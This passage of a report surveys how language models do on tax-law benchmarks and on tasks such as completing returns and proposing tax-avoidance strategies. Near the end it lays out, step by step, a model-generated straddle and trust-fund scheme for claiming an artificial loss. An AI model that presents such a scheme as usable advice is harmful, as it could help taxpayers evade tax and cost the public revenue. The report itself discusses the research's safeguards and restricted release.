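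For the last two rows, the researchers gave the models SARA's hand-written Prolog version of the statutes and five similar cases as examples, so the models had to translate only the facts of the new case. This gave the best results, but it depends on experts translating the law first, which also limited the 2020 Prolog system.

A simpler safeguard is to ask the model twice and accept the answer only if the two answers match. When GPT-5 answered directly, this cut wrong answers from 24 to 9 and left 18 cases unanswered.

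The cost estimates are rough. GPT-5's $299 average has a margin of error of plus or minus $288, because a few large mistakes can dominate the average. The rules also assume that the IRS catches every substantial understatement and that nobody ever recovers an overpayment.

### The 35 hard cases

In April 2026, Dou, Brena and colleagues reported a much lower figure in *DEONTICBENCH*, which tested models on questions about taxes, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and housing law. On 35 hard tax calculations from SARA, the best score in their main results was 44.4%, which o3 achieved by writing Prolog. A coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, reached 45.8% in a supplementary test.

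The lower scores reflect how the researchers chose the 35 cases, not a decline in the models' performance on SARA. o3 had got 75 of the full 100 cases right by the same method. To find hard cases, Dou and colleagues had o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each write two programs for every case, and marked a case as potentially hard if any of the six programs failed. Human reviewers then removed the ambiguous cases, and the researchers kept some of the rest as the hard set. A model that solved 44% of these 35 cases and all of the other 65 would score about 80% on the full set. Choosing cases that at least one of the three models had failed also puts those models at a disadvantage.

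The 44.4% is also imprecise because it comes from only 35 cases, and the researchers' 95% range is about 29% to 60%. They do not give the reasoning settings for their main results. In a separate test on the same cases, they varied how much the models reasoned, and more reasoning did not consistently help.

In one of their sample SARA cases, Alice's husband Harold died in February 2016, and she still maintains the home where she lives with her son. In 2017 she earns $236,422 and pays six farm workers $5,012 each. A model has to classify Alice as a "surviving spouse", which lets her use the rates for married couples, and include the federal unemployment tax she owes on the wages. That tax is about $1,804 of the $68,844 total.

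GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 repeatedly failed some hard cases like these when writing programs from scratch. Of the errors in those cases, 52% were mistakes about the facts, such as a person's filing status or who depended on whom. Another 35% came from applying the wrong rule, and 13% from arithmetic or thresholds. GPT-4's large errors in 2023 also came from misreading rather than arithmetic.

Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *DAR*, returned to the hard cases in June with models working as agents. The statutes were in a file that the model could search and reread without limit, rather than in the prompt, and the model could run short programs to do the arithmetic. GPT-5.2 improved from 30% to 60% in the set-up that worked best for it. The same set-up raised GPT-5.1 from 54% to 69% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 36% to 54%. The highest score, 77%, came from Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model from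 the Chinese company Alibaba, which had scored 53% without the tools.

Smaller open models often got worse. Qwen3.5-35B fell from 34% to 11% in the same set-up. Dou and colleagues attribute such drops to weaker judgement about how to use the tools, but the ten-minute limit on each task also contributed. Across all subjects tested, open models ran out of time in about a quarter of their attempts with this set-up.

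The researchers ran the two GPT models with reasoning switched off, so the June scores probably understate what those models can do. How researchers run a model can greatly affect its score. When answering directly, GPT-5.1 scored 16% in April and 54% in June on what both papers describe as the hard cases.

### Complete tax returns

The answer to a SARA question is one number, calculated under nine edited sections of the tax code. A real return has many lines, and the rules for them are spread across forms, instructions and tables. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) tested four models from Google and Anthropic on 51 invented federal returns for 2024. The models received every fact they needed about each taxpayer, such as wages and dependants' dates of birth, but had to rely on their own knowledge of that year's rules to complete the main form.

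The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, got every checked line right on 32% of the returns. It got 81% of the individual lines right, but one mistake makes the whole return wrong and often carries over into later lines. When Bock and colleagues allowed an error of up to $5 on each line, it got 52% of the returns right.

Many of the small errors came from calculating the tax from the tax brackets instead of looking it up in a printed table, as the IRS tells people to do for taxable incomes below $100,000. Claude Opus 4 calculated $2,789 on an income of $26,000, where the table gives $2,792. Other mistakes were more serious. In one return, a taxpayer had earned $1,222 in interest and paid a $1,212 penalty for withdrawing savings early. Claude Sonnet 4 subtracted the penalty from the interest and reported interest of $10, although the penalty belongs on a different form.

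Bock and colleagues conclude that taxpayers still need conventional tax software. They work for Column Tax, which makes such software, but they published the test returns and code, so others can check the result.

By October 2026, much newer models working unaided scored only slightly differently on this kind of test. In *Law and Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) used TaxCalcBench returns for 2025, including some state returns, and OpenAI's GPT-6 completed 38% of them correctly on its own. The returns and the tax year differ from those in the 2025 test, so the two scores are only roughly comparable.

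With web search, GPT-6 reached 66%. That suggests many of its errors without it came from missing or outdated rules, the same problem that made the livestream answer wrong. The search may also have turned up some of the answers, since Column Tax publishes its benchmark online.

Han and colleagues then had the models write tax software. Each model reads the official forms and instructions and writes a small function for each line that needs calculating. The full program has more than 10,000 lines of Lean, a language that can also express mathematical proofs. The researchers run it on sample returns from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program, and compare the results line by line. The model rewrites the function for any line that is wrong, and the process repeats for up to 20 rounds. After the repairs, the researchers test the finished program on the TaxCalcBench returns, which they did not use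 to find or fix errors.

The table gives the share of 2025 returns that were correct on every line:

| Method | GPT-6 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 38% | 40% | 40% | 6% |
| Direct answer with web search | 66% | 64% | 48% | not reported |
| Program, first attempt | 95% | 52.5% | 55% | 62.5% |
| Program, general debugging | 100% | 95% | 92.5% | 95% |
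| Program, line-by-line repair | 100% | 85% | 72.5% | 85% |

Writing a program made the largest difference for GPT-6 and Kimi K3, whose first programs scored about 57 percentage points higher than their direct answers. Repairing the program mattered more for the two Claude models. Ordinary debugging, in which the model revises the program after seeing how it ran, did better than the researchers' own line-by-line repair method for Kimi K3 and both Claude models. Debugging was less dependable on the 2024 returns, where GPT-6's first program got everything right but the debugged version got only 86%.

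The percentages are consistent with 50 returns for the direct answers and 40 for the programs, so the two methods may not have been tested on exactly the same returns. A perfect score also doesn't show that the program is right for every taxpayer, because the 2025 test returns exercised only about 73% of its branches, the points at which it treats taxpayers differently.

Han and colleagues also compared 50 of the functions that Claude Opus 5.5 had written with reference versions. For 43 of them, an AI agent proved that the two versions always give the same result. The other seven differed, six because the model had made a mistake and one because the reference version was wrong. That reference version used $400,000 for widowed taxpayers where the instructions specify $200,000. If the model's function had matched it, the error would have been hidden, as with SARA's answer for Alice and Bob.

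### OpenAI's own tax agents

Since demonstrating tax calculations with GPT-4, OpenAI has built a product for accountants called Tax AI, which it described in May 2026 in *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex*. Its engineers had spent six months developing the product with the investment company Thrive Holdings for Crete, a network of more than 30 accounting firms. After a product launch, engineers usually study the failures and correct them one at a time. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to build a system that could improve with less of this manual work.

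LeoDex's *OpenAI, Thrive Holdings launch 97% accurate self-improving tax AI* reports that the pilot processed 7,000 returns, mostly for individuals, estates and trusts. The accountants said the system saved them about a third of their preparation time, and their corrections fed back into it. At launch, the system filled in at least three-quarters of the fields correctly on 25% of the returns, and six weeks later on 86%.

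That is a much looser standard than TaxCalcBench's, under which a single wrong line makes the whole return wrong. Tax AI also has to extract figures from messy documents, whereas TaxCalcBench supplies them already organized. Tax AI's results indicate how useful it is to an accountant who checks its work, not how often it could complete a return alone.

### Shelter Check

Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme were still working towards Shelter Check, their planned tool for finding tax-avoidance strategies. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025), they tested how close models had come to doing this.

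The researchers assembled 36 known strategies, most of them from the IRS's public list of abusive transactions. Public descriptions leave out details needed to use a strategy, so tax lawyers had to reconstruct the steps, spending at least nine hours on each one. The researchers then gave two models the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, and asked for a strategy. A tax expert gave top marks to 11 of the 36 strategies from OpenAI's o1-preview, an early version of its o1 reasoning model, and to 7 of those from Claude 3.5.

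One of o1-preview's 11 appears to be new. It uses a common trust fund, in which several investors pool their money, and a straddle, a pair of financial bets in which one side gains whatever the other loses. Suppose that a taxpayer owns 90% of the fund, and that the two sides of the straddle stand at a loss of $100 and a gain of $100. The steps are then as follows:

1. The fund sells the losing side, and the taxpayer receives $90 of the loss for tax purposes.
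2. The other investors put in enough money to reduce the taxpayer's share to 10%.
3. Later in the same tax year, the fund sells the winning side, and the taxpayer receives only $10 of the gain.

The taxpayer can now claim a net loss of $80, although the straddle as a whole has lost nothing. Congress has restricted the use of straddles to create tax losses, but the strategy tries to avoid those restrictions by selling both sides in the same year. Blair-Stanek and colleagues searched court decisions and IRS documents and found no earlier version of the strategy. But they had given the model the relevant law and the goal from a related strategy, so it did not have to discover where to look.

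TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* carries an extract from the Tax Notes article that announced the result on 17 November 2025. The article says the strategy is "probably a loser in court" and poses little danger to the Treasury, but that it should be a "wake-up call" about the risk to tax revenues. The expert's top mark meant only that the strategy worked under the legal texts in the prompt, and a court can look beyond those.

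Shelter Check would also have to reject bad strategies, and the models were poor at this. The researchers changed one step in each of the 36 known strategies so that the strategy could no longer work. Claude 4 still rated 20 of the altered strategies viable, Gemini 2.5 rated 14 viable and o3 12. The models' grades for the newly generated strategies agreed only weakly to moderately with the expert's. A tax agency using these models would therefore still need a specialist to examine each proposal. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

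The same tool could help taxpayers avoid tax. The researchers have published only five of the 36 strategies, along with o1-preview's new one. They gave the full set to IRS researchers and offer it to others only under an agreement and only for work against tax avoidance.
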